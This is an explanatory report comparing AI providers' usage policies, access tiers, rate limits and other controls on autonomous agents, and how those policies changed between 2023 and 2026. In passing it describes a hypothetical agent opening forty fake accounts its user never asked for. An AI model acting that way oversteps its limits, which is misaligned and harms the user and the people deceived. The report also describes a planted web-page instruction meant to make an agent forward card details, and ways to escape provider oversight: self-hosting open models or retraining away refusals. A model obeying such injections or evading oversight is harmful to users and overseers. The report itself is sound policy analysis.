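# Usage policies, access tiers and rate limits as controls on autonomous AI use

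## What can a model provider control when its model runs as an agent?

A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. People use the model through the provider's own apps or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive replies. Some of that software runs the model as an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using tools with little human input between steps.

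Providers set their own rules for models that run as agents. A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists the uses that are forbidden or allowed only under certain conditions, and the provider's terms of service make it binding. An access tier is an account level that determines which models and tools a customer may use, and how much. A rate limit caps requests, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) or hours of use within a period. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that the developers alone decide what counts as acceptable, and rarely explain how they enforce it.

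The idea of controlled access predates today's agents. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a developer worried about misuse should keep the model on its own servers and give users access to only some of its abilities, because it can't take back a model it has published. By running the model itself, the developer can monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could query but not download.

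### The agent loop

Imagine a travel firm with eight employees that offers a booking assistant on its website. A traveller types that she has to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday and wants to pay under 200 euros. The firm has some code and a web browser running on a virtual machine. It has no model, so it rents one through an API. A booking then goes like this:

1. The firm's software sends the provider a request containing the traveller's message, the firm's own instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing.
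2. On the provider's servers, the model produces either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool, for example to click at a certain point on the screen.
3. If the reply is a tool request, the firm's software performs the click in its own browser.
4. The software sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's reply and the result of the click, often a fresh screenshot.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without requesting a tool.

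This cycle is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same sequence for the company's Claude models and states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

The firm owns the browser, but the agent can't choose its next move without sending another request to the provider's servers. OpenAI's engineers chose to make each Codex request self-contained, so the program resends the whole conversation every time and condenses it only when it grows too long for the model to read at once. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single instruction. If the travel assistant works the same way, each request gives the provider the traveller's original wish and the pages and clicks so far. At each request, the provider can answer, refuse, slow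 the firm down or cut it off.

Some tools run on the provider's own servers. With Anthropic's web search, for example, the model may search several times before the firm's software receives a response.

Still, the provider sees the actions its model requests, not the actions being carried out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the feature that lets Claude operate a desktop, explains that the model can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The firm's software runs them in order and may send back only the final screenshot. Because one reply can complete a multistep action, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action. The provider also receives only a description of each tool and whatever result the firm's software reports, not the code behind the tool.

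The provider has even less control over scripts that the model writes. Suppose the model writes a small program that checks fares every minute and buys a ticket when the price drops. The firm can run that program for weeks without calling the model again, so the provider's only chance to read it is while the model is writing it.

### Promises, gates and technical limits

A provider has three kinds of control over this loop: promises, gates and technical limits. A promise is a contract term in which the customer agrees not to do something. This works only if the customer keeps its word or fears getting caught. A gate restricts who gets access and to what, and getting past it takes the right credentials or convincing false ones. A technical limit stops the system from doing something, whatever the customer signed or wants, and getting past it takes a workaround.

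The provider can control the travel firm's access at sign-up. The firm can't run its agent on an employee's personal subscription, because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid account sharing and bar access by bots or scripts, except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. So the firm opens an API account, and the provider can ask who the firm is and where it operates. Until November 2022, OpenAI also required developers to register their applications. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that OpenAI replaced registration with a mix of automated and manual monitoring for violations.

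A customer who opens an account also accepts a contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow the customer and its users to use the service only in compliance with the usage policy. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through the customer's application. If a traveller uses the booking assistant to test stolen card numbers, the firm has to answer to OpenAI for it. Accepting the contract commits the firm to these terms but doesn't change how the agent's loop runs.

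The account tier is a gate again: it settles which models the new account can call, and how much it can use them.

The provider has only partial control over which tools an agent can use. It decides which models and platforms support its own tools; in late 2026 Anthropic's desktop tool did not work in Claude Managed Agents, one of the company's own agent products. It can completely withdraw a tool that it runs itself, such as web search, but not one that the travel firm runs, because the firm could write its own clicking tool and describe it to the model. Anthropic recommends the official version, saying that Claude was trained on those exact tools and calls them more reliably than custom equivalents. If that is right, the firm's agent would be less reliable without the official tool, but it would probably still work.

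Rate limits are technical controls that usually vary by access tier. A single booking may take dozens of requests, so a cap that a person chatting with the model would never notice can stall an agent. But the customer sets many of the caps in an agent's loop. Anthropic's sample code for desktop control stops after ten rounds by default, and the developer can change that number. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, likewise describes tools, permissions and cost limits as settings the developer controls. Even the cap on Anthropic's own server-side searches only pauses the work, and the model continues when the customer's software sends the conversation back.

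Providers can also use safeguard classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag or block risky requests and outputs. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden text instructing the agent to forward the traveller's card details. When Claude operates a desktop, Anthropic's classifiers scan the screenshots for such planted instructions. If they detect one, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic's support staff to switch this protection off, since it works poorly for an agent with no human available. An opt-out makes more sense for a safeguard like this, which protects the customer, than for one that protects other people from the customer. The model can also refuse a request, which ends the loop.

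A provider's last resort is a ban. OpenAI warns that users who break its rules may lose access, though they can appeal, and Klyman lists a milder penalty, reducing the number of queries a user may send. A ban stops an agent at its next request, even in the middle of a task. The agent may have booked a flight but not a hotel, and the provider can't undo the booking. The provider also needs grounds for closing the account, which the contract supplies. A firm's promise to follow the usage policy may do little to restrain the firm, but it gives the provider the right to end its access.

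### How terms pass from one party to the next

The travel firm's arrangement has three parties, with the model provider selling to the firm as its business customer and the traveller as the end user. Many sales involve a fourth party. This may be a cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Google's, that offers the provider's model among its own services, or an intermediary, a business that gives other people direct access to the model. Intermediaries include resellers and services that route requests to whichever model the customer picks.

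Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, from people using the company's own apps to the end users of products built on Claude. The traveller, though, has signed nothing with Anthropic. xAI's agreement with businesses that build its models into their products explicitly creates no direct contract between xAI and the end users, and the customer stays responsible to xAI. So the provider's contract binds the firm, which then has to bind the traveller. OpenAI's services agreement requires the customer not to permit violations by its end users. For team and enterprise plans, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require the customer to tell its users that Anthropic's policies apply to them.

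Anthropic's usage policy still applies to customers who buy access to its models through another company. In an older set of terms for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Anthropic required customers to follow its acceptable use policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use. It also asked them to make "reasonable efforts" to hold their own users to the policy. Anthropic (2024) limited customers on Google's cloud, and those customers' users, to the countries it supports. The terms that Anthropic attaches to orders through Carahsoft, a reseller, also bind customers and their users to the usage policy.

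The duties therefore pass down the chain fairly well, though "reasonable efforts" is a weaker duty than a flat ban on permitting violations. Information about who is using the model reaches the provider much less reliably. Requests from all of the firm's travellers can arrive under the firm's one account, and the provider may not have a name for any of them. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the company has since replaced, reserved a right to suspend a single end user as well as the whole customer, but a provider can use such a right only if it or the firm can tell one traveller from another. The private contracts between providers and cloud platforms are even less clear. Klyman found that they often include use restrictions, but could not establish how far they alter the published policy.

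OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which set conditions for each product, override the customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict. Anthropic's service-specific terms work the same way. A firm that reads only the main contract can therefore miss the rule that governs its agent.

Intermediaries put the most distance between a provider and the person instructing its model. The provider may not know who that person is, and the intermediary may know little more than their payment details. OpenAI's policy effective 20 November 2026 requires its prior review and approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval, so the travel firm can go ahead. It would need approval if it began selling other travel agencies direct access to the model.

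### Open-weight models

Every gate and technical limit described so far works only if someone other than the customer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) of an open-weight model and run it without the provider. The agent loop works just as well with such a model. Codex's code is public, and users can change the address it sends requests to. InfoQ (2026) points out that Codex can use an open model hosted on the user's own machine. The travel firm could do the same with its assistant by keeping the browser and the loop and changing the address.

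A firm that ran a downloaded model on its own machines would need no provider account and would face no provider-set tier or cap. The agent's screenshots would pass between the firm's machines, and the model's developer would see none of them. The downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but Shevlane observed that whoever holds the parameters can retrain the model to remove them. Shevlane also reviewed technical locks that researchers had proposed for downloaded models, such as encrypting the parameters so that the model performs well only with a secret key, and still called control over local copies "an uphill struggle".

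Once a developer has openly released a model's parameters, the licence is the only control it has left. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison, 12 openly released the parameters of their flagship models, and several of them wrote use restrictions into the licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence alone covered more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. No access check or technical limit enforces such a licence. If the travel firm breaks it, the developer is unlikely to find out unless somebody reports the breach, and there is no account to close.

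A firm without the hardware to run an open-weight model can rent one from a hosting company. The firm then has an account again, which the host can close. But it is the host that sets the terms and monitors use, and a firm that dislikes the terms can run the same model through another host.

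## What do providers' usage policies now say about agents?

A provider's usage policy determines what counts as a breach, whether the provider can close the user's account or, as with a downloaded model, can rely only on its licence. Early policies dealt mostly with what people got a model to write. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024.

Klyman studied the policies of 30 model developers, 19 of them based in the United States. He looked for binding restrictions in each developer's terms of service, its main model's licence, or a separate document that either of these made binding. He read every policy line by line and compiled a list of 127 prohibited uses from the developers' own wording, then reread the policies to mark which of these uses each one explicitly mentioned. Twenty-six policies mentioned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 mentioned harassment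 or abuse. Discrimination, privacy and child harm each appeared in 21 policies, while weapons and surveillance each appeared in only 7. Among developers that kept their models closed, Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, compared with 46 for OpenAI and 14 for the startup Writer.

These totals reflect how detailed a policy is more than how strict it is. Klyman counted a use only if the policy referred to it in nearly the same words, so a developer that banned all crime in a single line would score lower than one that listed twenty crimes.

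Klyman also distinguished usage policies, which govern users, from the rules a developer sets for the model's behaviour. This distinction is easy to keep when a person types a request and reads the answer. With an agent, the user sets a goal and the model picks the steps, so a rule for users has to cover steps the user never asked for and may not know about.

### Seven providers' current policies

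The two newest usage policies are Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to the magazine Business Today, and OpenAI's on 20 November. xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, has a current policy that took effect on 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026).

The other texts are older. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024, version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services from April 2025, and Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) from November 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded small edits to Mistral's policy in June 2026, such as a new form for reporting violations, and found no substantive change in September (*Mistral AI Usage Policy*, 2026). Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* each cover one generation of the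 company's open-weight models.

| Provider | Rule on autonomous action | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, and lists 12 such areas | Review the action |
| Anthropic | Sets conditions for recommendations in 11 high-risk areas and for six kinds of dangerous physical action; makes users responsible for what their agents do | A qualified person reviews the recommendation beforehand; a qualified operator can stop the equipment |
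| Google | Bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains | Supervise the decisions |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Bars high-stakes automated decisions about people, and unauthorised actions on others' behalf | No exception for human review |
| Microsoft | Sets duties for any system that decides and acts with little or no human intervention; bars consequential actions without oversight | Monitor the system and intervene when appropriate |
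| Mistral | No rule on agents or automated decisions | No duty specific to agents |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bars uses that break the law or violate others' rights | Not allow others to use the model in these ways |

Mistral and Meta treat downloaded models differently. Meta's policies apply to anyone who uses Llama, wherever it runs. Mistral exempts its open models from its usage policy, along with products that run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. Mistral's policy would apply to the travel firm with the booking assistant if it rented a model through Mistral's platform, but not if it downloaded an open one.

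### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

OpenAI bars "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The October 2025 version used "decisions" instead of "actions", and the new text also covers transactions, submissions and "other steps". The change matters for agents because an agent that fills in and files a residence application makes no decision about the case, but a wrong date on the form could get the application rejected. Under the old wording, the user could argue that only the immigration office had decided anything, whereas the new wording covers the filing itself.

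OpenAI's clause applies if a step would "materially affect" someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. The listed areas are critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, safety components of products, national security and policing, and migration. The words "such as" introduce the list, so OpenAI can apply the clause to other areas.

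OpenAI doesn't define human review. Presumably it means that someone checks a step before the agent takes it, since a person who reads the log the next morning can't recall a form the agent has already submitted. But the policy doesn't specify when the review has to happen, whether the reviewer must know the field, or whether one person may approve a thousand steps at once. A company that wants to run an agent at scale has an incentive to choose the least demanding interpretation.

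Some uses remain prohibited even with human review. An agent may not break into someone else's computer system, even if a person approves every command. It also may not write training tasks, score outputs or build practice environments for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own. A customer who uses an agent on a machine-learning project therefore has to know what the resulting model is for.

OpenAI requires intermediaries to get approval but gives no criteria or timetable for it. Ordinary applications need no approval, but with agents it is hard to tell the two apart. Suppose a platform lets customers write their own instructions, connect their own tools and launch their own agents. The platform could plausibly argue that the model only powers its features, and OpenAI could equally plausibly argue that the customers are using the model directly. Other providers restrict resale too. ConductAtlas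 recorded in September 2026 that Meta's API terms bar developers from reselling access through aggregators, gateways or proxies without prior written permission. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

### Anthropic's rules on recommendations and machines

Anthropic's main requirement applies earlier than OpenAI's, when the agent makes a recommendation. If a clinic's agent reads blood tests and proposes changes to patients' doses, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" each proposal, with the authority to change it, before it reaches a patient as advice or anyone carries it out. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the clinic must clearly tell the patient that AI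 produced the recommendation, though it need not name Claude.

Besides medicine, the 11 areas include legal advice, personal investment and tax advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. For most of them, Anthropic specifies which acts count. Employment, for instance, covers ranking candidates and setting shifts as well as hiring and firing. Unlike OpenAI's list, Anthropic's is exhaustive, so a recommendation in any other area needs no reviewer, however much it matters to someone. Policing and criminal justice are not on the list because Anthropic prohibits making or suggesting decisions in those areas.

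The conditions don't apply to general information, to internal drafts that aren't the final recommendation, or to carrying out a decision a person has already made. They also don't apply where the software follows a fixed rule and the model makes no judgement about the individual. Where the law allows, an agent may pay an insurance claim or grant a public benefit without a reviewer, but only if the outcome is wholly favourable, which excludes a reduced payment.

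Anthropic has a second set of conditions for machines. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could, for example:

- drive or fly where people may be present;
- strike or crush someone;
- release hazardous energy or materials;
- give a drug or operate inside a body;
- override alarms or emergency shutoffs;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could cause injury.

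For example, a qualified person must be able to watch a warehouse robot arm and stop it at any time. The arm must stop or hold a safe position when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's servers. Its limits on speed, force and reach must be built into the arm or into a controller that works independently of the model. The speed then stays capped even if the model sends a command for a dangerously fast swing, whether through its own error or because somebody planted an instruction.

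This is a contractual promise to install a technical limit, and it's the most concrete safety rule in any of the seven policies. It still depends on the customer, because Anthropic doesn't build the controller. The policy also sets no limit on how many machines one operator may watch. A person with stop buttons for sixty arms would seem to satisfy the text, but would be much slower to notice a problem than someone watching a single arm.

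Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that any agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including in "actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". The rules for users therefore also cover steps that a model chooses. If a shop owner tells an agent to get more followers and the agent opens forty fake accounts, the owner has broken the policy, even though they never asked for fake accounts. The clause contains no defence for harm the user couldn't have foreseen and doesn't specify which precautions would be enough.

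Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page from March that predates the new policy, gives examples of forbidden agent uses. They include tracking people online without notice or consent, building copies of legitimate websites, spamming crisis helplines, filing abuse reports in bulk, and using someone's stored credentials to get into their account. Nearly all of these would be abuse if a person did them by hand. An agent makes them easier and faster to do, but the page doesn't present the agent's independence as a problem in itself.

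### An agent that screens tenants

A letting agency has one flat and 200 applicants. Its AI agent reads and scores the applications, picks ten applicants to invite to a viewing, and emails rejections to the other 190. Nobody at the agency looks at the scores until the ten names appear in the calendar.

As it stands, the agent breaches both companies' policies. OpenAI's list includes housing, and a rejection decides whether someone gets the home, so the clause covers sending 190 rejections without human review. Anthropic's housing entry covers "approving, denying, or ranking" a rental application, so the agency needed a reviewer for the scores as well as the rejections. It also had to tell applicants that AI was involved.

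If the agency adds a reviewer, an experienced letting manager might open a list of the 190 names with a score beside each, read it for two minutes and click "approve all". Under OpenAI's policy this is arguably enough, since a human has reviewed the rejections. Under Anthropic's, the manager has the right experience and the authority to change the result, so compliance depends on whether the review was meaningful. Anthropic sets no minimum time per case, and doesn't require the reviewer to open the applications or the agency to record how often the reviewer disagrees with the model. Two minutes for 190 people looks too short to be meaningful and an hour per applicant would be enough, but the agency has to guess where the threshold lies between them.

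The comparison reverses if the agency drops the scores and instructs its agent to reject anyone whose income is below three times the rent. The agent then applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgement, so Anthropic's exclusion appears to cover it and the agency would need no reviewer. OpenAI has no such exclusion. The agency would need a person to review the automated rejection because it affects the applicant's access to housing, regardless of who chose the rule. OpenAI's policy is less strict about what a review involves but covers more of the cases in which software alone rejects someone.

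The phrase "materially affect" is harder to apply when nobody is rejected. An agent might only schedule viewings, but give the last slots to the applicants it scores lowest, who then see the flat after someone else has signed the lease. Anthropic's word "ranking" probably covers this. Under OpenAI's text, the agency could say that a late appointment is a minor inconvenience, though an applicant who has lost three flats that way would disagree. OpenAI's broader test works better for repairs. An agent that decides which tenants get their heating fixed first does nothing that Anthropic lists under housing, but in January the order could affect someone's safety, which is one of the interests OpenAI names.

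Accepting a tenant may also require review, because Anthropic waives review for certain wholly favourable outcomes in insurance, healthcare and public benefits, but not in housing. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but it may be that accepting one applicant usually means rejecting the others.

A private landlord who does the same thing in a personal ChatGPT account is subject to a stricter rule. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on them, and name housing decisions as an example. The rule has no exception for human review, so a landlord who carefully reviews every rejection could satisfy the usage policy and still breach the terms.

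The other providers' rules lead to different results for the same agent. Google would accept it with "human supervision", which may require less than a review of each case, and its clause covers only decisions with a detrimental impact. Microsoft's code doesn't name housing but requires "appropriate human oversight" of actions that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities. Microsoft also urges caution in housing in the documentation for its agent-building service. xAI appears to ban the agent even with a human reviewer. However, the ban appears under a heading about failing to comply with laws and regulations, so a customer might argue that it covers only unlawful decisions. A customer might also argue that a decision isn't automated if a human really checks it. Mistral's policy has no specific rule for this case, only general duties to obey the law and not to promote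 discrimination.

Klyman warned in 2024 that differences among policies could fragment the AI supply chain. For example, if the letting agency buys access through a service that switches between models, its duties may change with each switch, even though its agent and applicants stay the same. The safe course is to follow the strictest of these models' policies, which here probably means not using the agent to reject anyone.

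### Exceptions written into the policies

Some customers can get permission for uses that the policies otherwise prohibit. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments. An exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions, and may come with written terms. The policy text does not rule out an exception to the human-review clause, so an insurer with strong safeguards could ask for one. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and approved customers must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

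OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* states that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. Readers therefore can't tell from the public policy alone what a particular large customer may do.

Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its use restrictions by contract for certain government customers, to fit their public mission and legal authority. Anthropic judges whether the contract and its safeguards are adequate. It also runs programmes through which users can apply to have the automated safeguards relaxed for work such as security research.

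Google's exception is much broader. Google may set its rules aside for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or when substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and its policy doesn't describe how to apply for an exception. Microsoft allows otherwise forbidden content for testing and improving safety systems, but this exception covers only content, so the duty to oversee an agent's actions still applies. xAI lets official testers and people with its written consent circumvent safeguards.

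### Does any policy limit autonomy itself?

The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral do not limit how long an agent may run or how many agents a customer may run at once, and none forbids an agent to choose its own goals. A programmer could start 200 agents on a Friday evening, tell them to improve a piece of free software however they think best, and leave them running until Monday. This would not in itself breach any of the six policies if the agents did nothing otherwise forbidden, although Microsoft's code would require the programmer to have controls in place. Rate limits might stop the agents before Monday, but they are account settings rather than rules about acceptable use.

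A few clauses restrict automation to protect the providers' own platforms. Anthropic bars automated account creation and the use of several accounts to avoid detection. xAI forbids access through unauthorised bots and scripts. A customer with one properly registered account could comply with all of these rules and still run an agent unattended for months.

Microsoft comes closest to regulating autonomy directly. Its code has a section on systems that can decide and act independently, "with limited to no human intervention", and the duties in it apply in every field. The customer must:

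- give people adequate controls to monitor the system, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate, especially before sensitive or irreversible actions that may cause harm;
- add controls that warn of failures and remedy them, as appropriate;
- document what the system can do by itself, where its limits lie and how it makes decisions.

Travel isn't on OpenAI's list or Anthropic's, so the travel firm's booking assistant could normally buy a ticket without a human reviewer under either policy, although Anthropic would require the firm to tell travellers that they are dealing with AI. If the firm built the assistant on Microsoft's services and let it book without asking, the firm would also have to give staff a way to watch the bookings and step in, and take particular care over non-refundable tickets. The programmer with 200 agents would have to be able to monitor and stop them too. But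 Microsoft doesn't appear to require anyone to be watching at a given moment, and words like "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the standard largely to the customer.

There's a good argument for restricting what agents are used for and their use in sensitive fields, rather than their autonomy. How long an agent runs is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. One agent could spend three weeks translating a company's old manuals without harming anyone, while another could empty a pensioner's bank account in a single step. A cap on the number of agents would burden the company without preventing the theft.

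The argument is weaker when nobody knows what the agent will do. A rule against harmful ends works best when a person has an end in mind and can check whether the policy allows it. An agent that works unattended for days may take a harmful step that its user neither wanted nor foresaw, in a field where no policy requires a reviewer. Under Anthropic's responsibility clause, it is clear who is answerable, but only after the agent has acted. A duty to monitor, like Microsoft's, at least gives someone the means to stop the agent before it takes that step, and the provider doesn't have to guess which fields will be dangerous.

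## How often have usage policies changed since 2023, and in what direction?

OpenAI and Anthropic each revise their usage policy about once a year. The changelog in OpenAI's policy lists five revisions since the start of 2023, on average about eleven months apart. Changes were much more frequent in 2021 and 2022, for which the changelog has nine entries, roughly one every eleven weeks. Anthropic has made three main revisions to its September 2023 policy, after gaps of about nine, fifteen and fourteen months.

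The table uses the date each text took effect or, if the provider doesn't give one, the date of the text or its changelog entry.

| Date | Provider | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | OpenAI | Merged its policies on use cases and on content; gave more detail on banned activities in high-risk industries |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Rewrote the policy and dropped the words "military and warfare" |
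| April 2024 | Meta | Issued a separate policy for Llama 3 |
| 6 June 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced a ban on automated credit, job and housing decisions with a duty of human review; spelled out its ban on political uses |
| December 2024 | Google | Issued its current text |
| 29 January 2025 | OpenAI | Clarified prohibitions under applicable laws |
| April 2025 | Meta | Issued a separate policy for Llama 4 |
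| 15 September 2025 | Anthropic | Limited its high-risk rules to consumer-facing uses; relaxed its political rules; added a section on hacking |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI | Adopted one policy for all its products |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic | Applied its high-risk rules to anyone; added rules for machines; lifted a ban on personalised campaign targeting |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | Extended its human-review rule from decisions to actions; required approval for intermediaries |

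Google's text has not changed in almost two years. Each of Meta's policies covers a single generation of models, so a stricter policy for Llama 4 does not apply to the copies of Llama 3 that people already run.

### From bans to conditions

Several outright bans have turned into permissions with conditions attached. Suppose a staffing company has an agent built on Claude screen job applicants and send employers a shortlist. Its duties would have changed with each of Anthropic's texts:

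- **September 2023.** Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about people's employability, so the agent could not reject applicants by itself.
- **June 2024.** Anthropic allowed such decisions if a qualified professional in the field reviewed them first and the company disclosed that it was using Anthropic's services.
- **September 2025.** Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded "business to business interactions". The staffing company sells to employers, so it could argue that it no longer needed a reviewer.
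- **November 2026.** The requirements cover anyone who uses Claude to screen or rank candidates, so the company needs a reviewer again.

The 2026 text widened the rules that Anthropic had narrowed a year earlier, but it didn't fully restore the 2024 version. The 2024 text required the reviewer to be a professional in the field, whereas relevant experience can now be enough. The 2026 list of high-risk uses also omits automatically generated journalism, which the 2024 list included.

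Anthropic described both changes as clarifications. In 2025 it said it was "clarifying" that the rules applied to consumer-facing outputs, and Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the 2026 announcement as saying that the updates "clarify our requirements for high-risk use cases". Infobae, a news site, reported that the requirements were not new and that Anthropic had rewritten them to answer common questions about when they apply. But a staffing company that had dropped its reviewer in 2025 would see them as new.

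Outside readers can also miss the direction of a policy change. The law firm Baker Donelson wrote in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's October 2025 revision and Anthropic's August 2025 revision both emphasised human oversight. Anthropic's did, but it also exempted business-to-business uses from the oversight requirement.

OpenAI's rule on military use went from a ban to an approval process. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy banned using the service to harm oneself or others and kept weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. It probably allowed an army to get help with purchase orders, which the old policy had banned. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported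 the change, which OpenAI had not announced.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He declined to say whether the ban on harm still covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, said the old wording clearly disallowed military uses, while the new wording emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. By October 2025, OpenAI barred national security and intelligence uses that it had not reviewed and approved, and the 2026 text extends this rule to law enforcement. The policy is looser than in 2023 for military customers that OpenAI approves.

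Anthropic tightened its rules on political use in 2024 and loosened them in 2025. The 2023 policy barred businesses from political campaigning and lobbying. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) specified that nobody could use Anthropic's products to promote a candidate, party, issue or position. In 2025 Anthropic replaced this with narrower bans on deceiving or targeting voters and disrupting elections, because users had told it that the blanket rule also blocked policy research and civic education.

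Anthropic's 2026 revision also lifts the general ban on personalised campaign targeting. The ban had hindered useful work, such as nonprofits writing voting information in several languages, according to Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don't be a bully, says Anthropic*. From 12 November, a campaign could have an agent write a different leaflet for each of 50,000 voters, as long as it deceived nobody and didn't misuse their personal data. Every earlier version prohibited this. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 policies both ban political campaigning and lobbying.

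### OpenAI's application review

OpenAI's biggest change to how customers get access came before 2023. Its early policies limited which kinds of application developers could build. In its changelog for February 2021, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. It added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021, and in an entry that November it mentioned a list of uses that it "almost always approved". In March 2022 it reorganised the policy document around a process it called App Review, in which developers submitted an application and waited for approval.

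OpenAI removed this process in two steps, about two weeks apart. On 25 October 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting, as long as they complied with its policies. On 9 November it dropped the registration requirement too and relied on monitoring instead. A travel firm would have needed OpenAI's approval to launch a booking assistant in the summer of 2022, but by the end of that year it could launch one without telling OpenAI what it had built.

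This loosened control more than any later change of wording, because it removed a review that applications had to pass. The remaining controls were the developer's promise to follow the policy and monitoring, which could miss violations. There was a case for the change, since a reviewer who reads a description of an application can't know how its users will behave, while monitoring covers actual use. But monitoring usually finds a harmful application only after people have started using it.

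The 2026 policy partly restores advance approval, but it applies to intermediaries rather than ordinary applications. One approved intermediary may serve thousands of customers whom OpenAI never reviews.

### Rules that became stricter

The rules on hacking, weapons and machines have grown longer, though some of the new text only adds detail to older bans. Anthropic added a section on computer and network attacks in 2025, citing rapid advances in agents and the risk of malware and abuse at scale. Its 2023 policy already banned malware and unauthorised access to computer systems, so most hacking that violates the new section would also have violated the old policy.

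The weapons rule has changed in a similar way. Anthropic's 2024 text banned producing, modifying or designing weapons. The 2026 text also bans software for targeting and fire control, and putting weapons on drones or other autonomous vehicles. A developer who wrote only the targeting software can no longer argue that it's allowed because it isn't itself a weapon, as they might have in 2024.

The controls for machines are an addition, and so is OpenAI's change from "high-stakes decisions" to "high-stakes actions", although OpenAI lists it as a clarification. Both changes apply to what a model does rather than what it writes. Infobae reported that Anthropic revised its policy partly because people needed clearer examples of how its rules apply to Claude's autonomous tasks.

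At least one of OpenAI's rules became narrower. The October 2025 policy barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional. The 2026 version bars building or offering AI tools that give *others* such advice. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease might have worried that the old wording covered her, but the new wording clearly doesn't. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention this change.

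### Why counts of revisions mislead

A provider's changelog can leave out edits. In a printout of its policy from 3 October 2025, OpenAI says it holds people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services. In the 7 November version, the phrase is "inappropriate use". The edit obviously corrected a slip, but it shows that OpenAI can change the page without adding a changelog entry.

Automated trackers overcount policy changes. ConductAtlas, in its *OpenAI Usage Policies* records (2026), logged five changes between 23 May and 29 July 2026, a period for which OpenAI's changelog has no entry. According to ConductAtlas, four of the five did not change the policy's substance. Three altered the page's language menu, and ConductAtlas found identical text before and after the 26 July change. In March it also logged the removal of a subtitle in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026).

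Some of ConductAtlas' records are misleading about what changed. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) recorded this as a policy change, even though Anthropic had refused to change the policy. The tracker's model-generated summary of the November 2026 revision presents the ban on weapons development as new, but Anthropic had already banned designing weapons in 2023.

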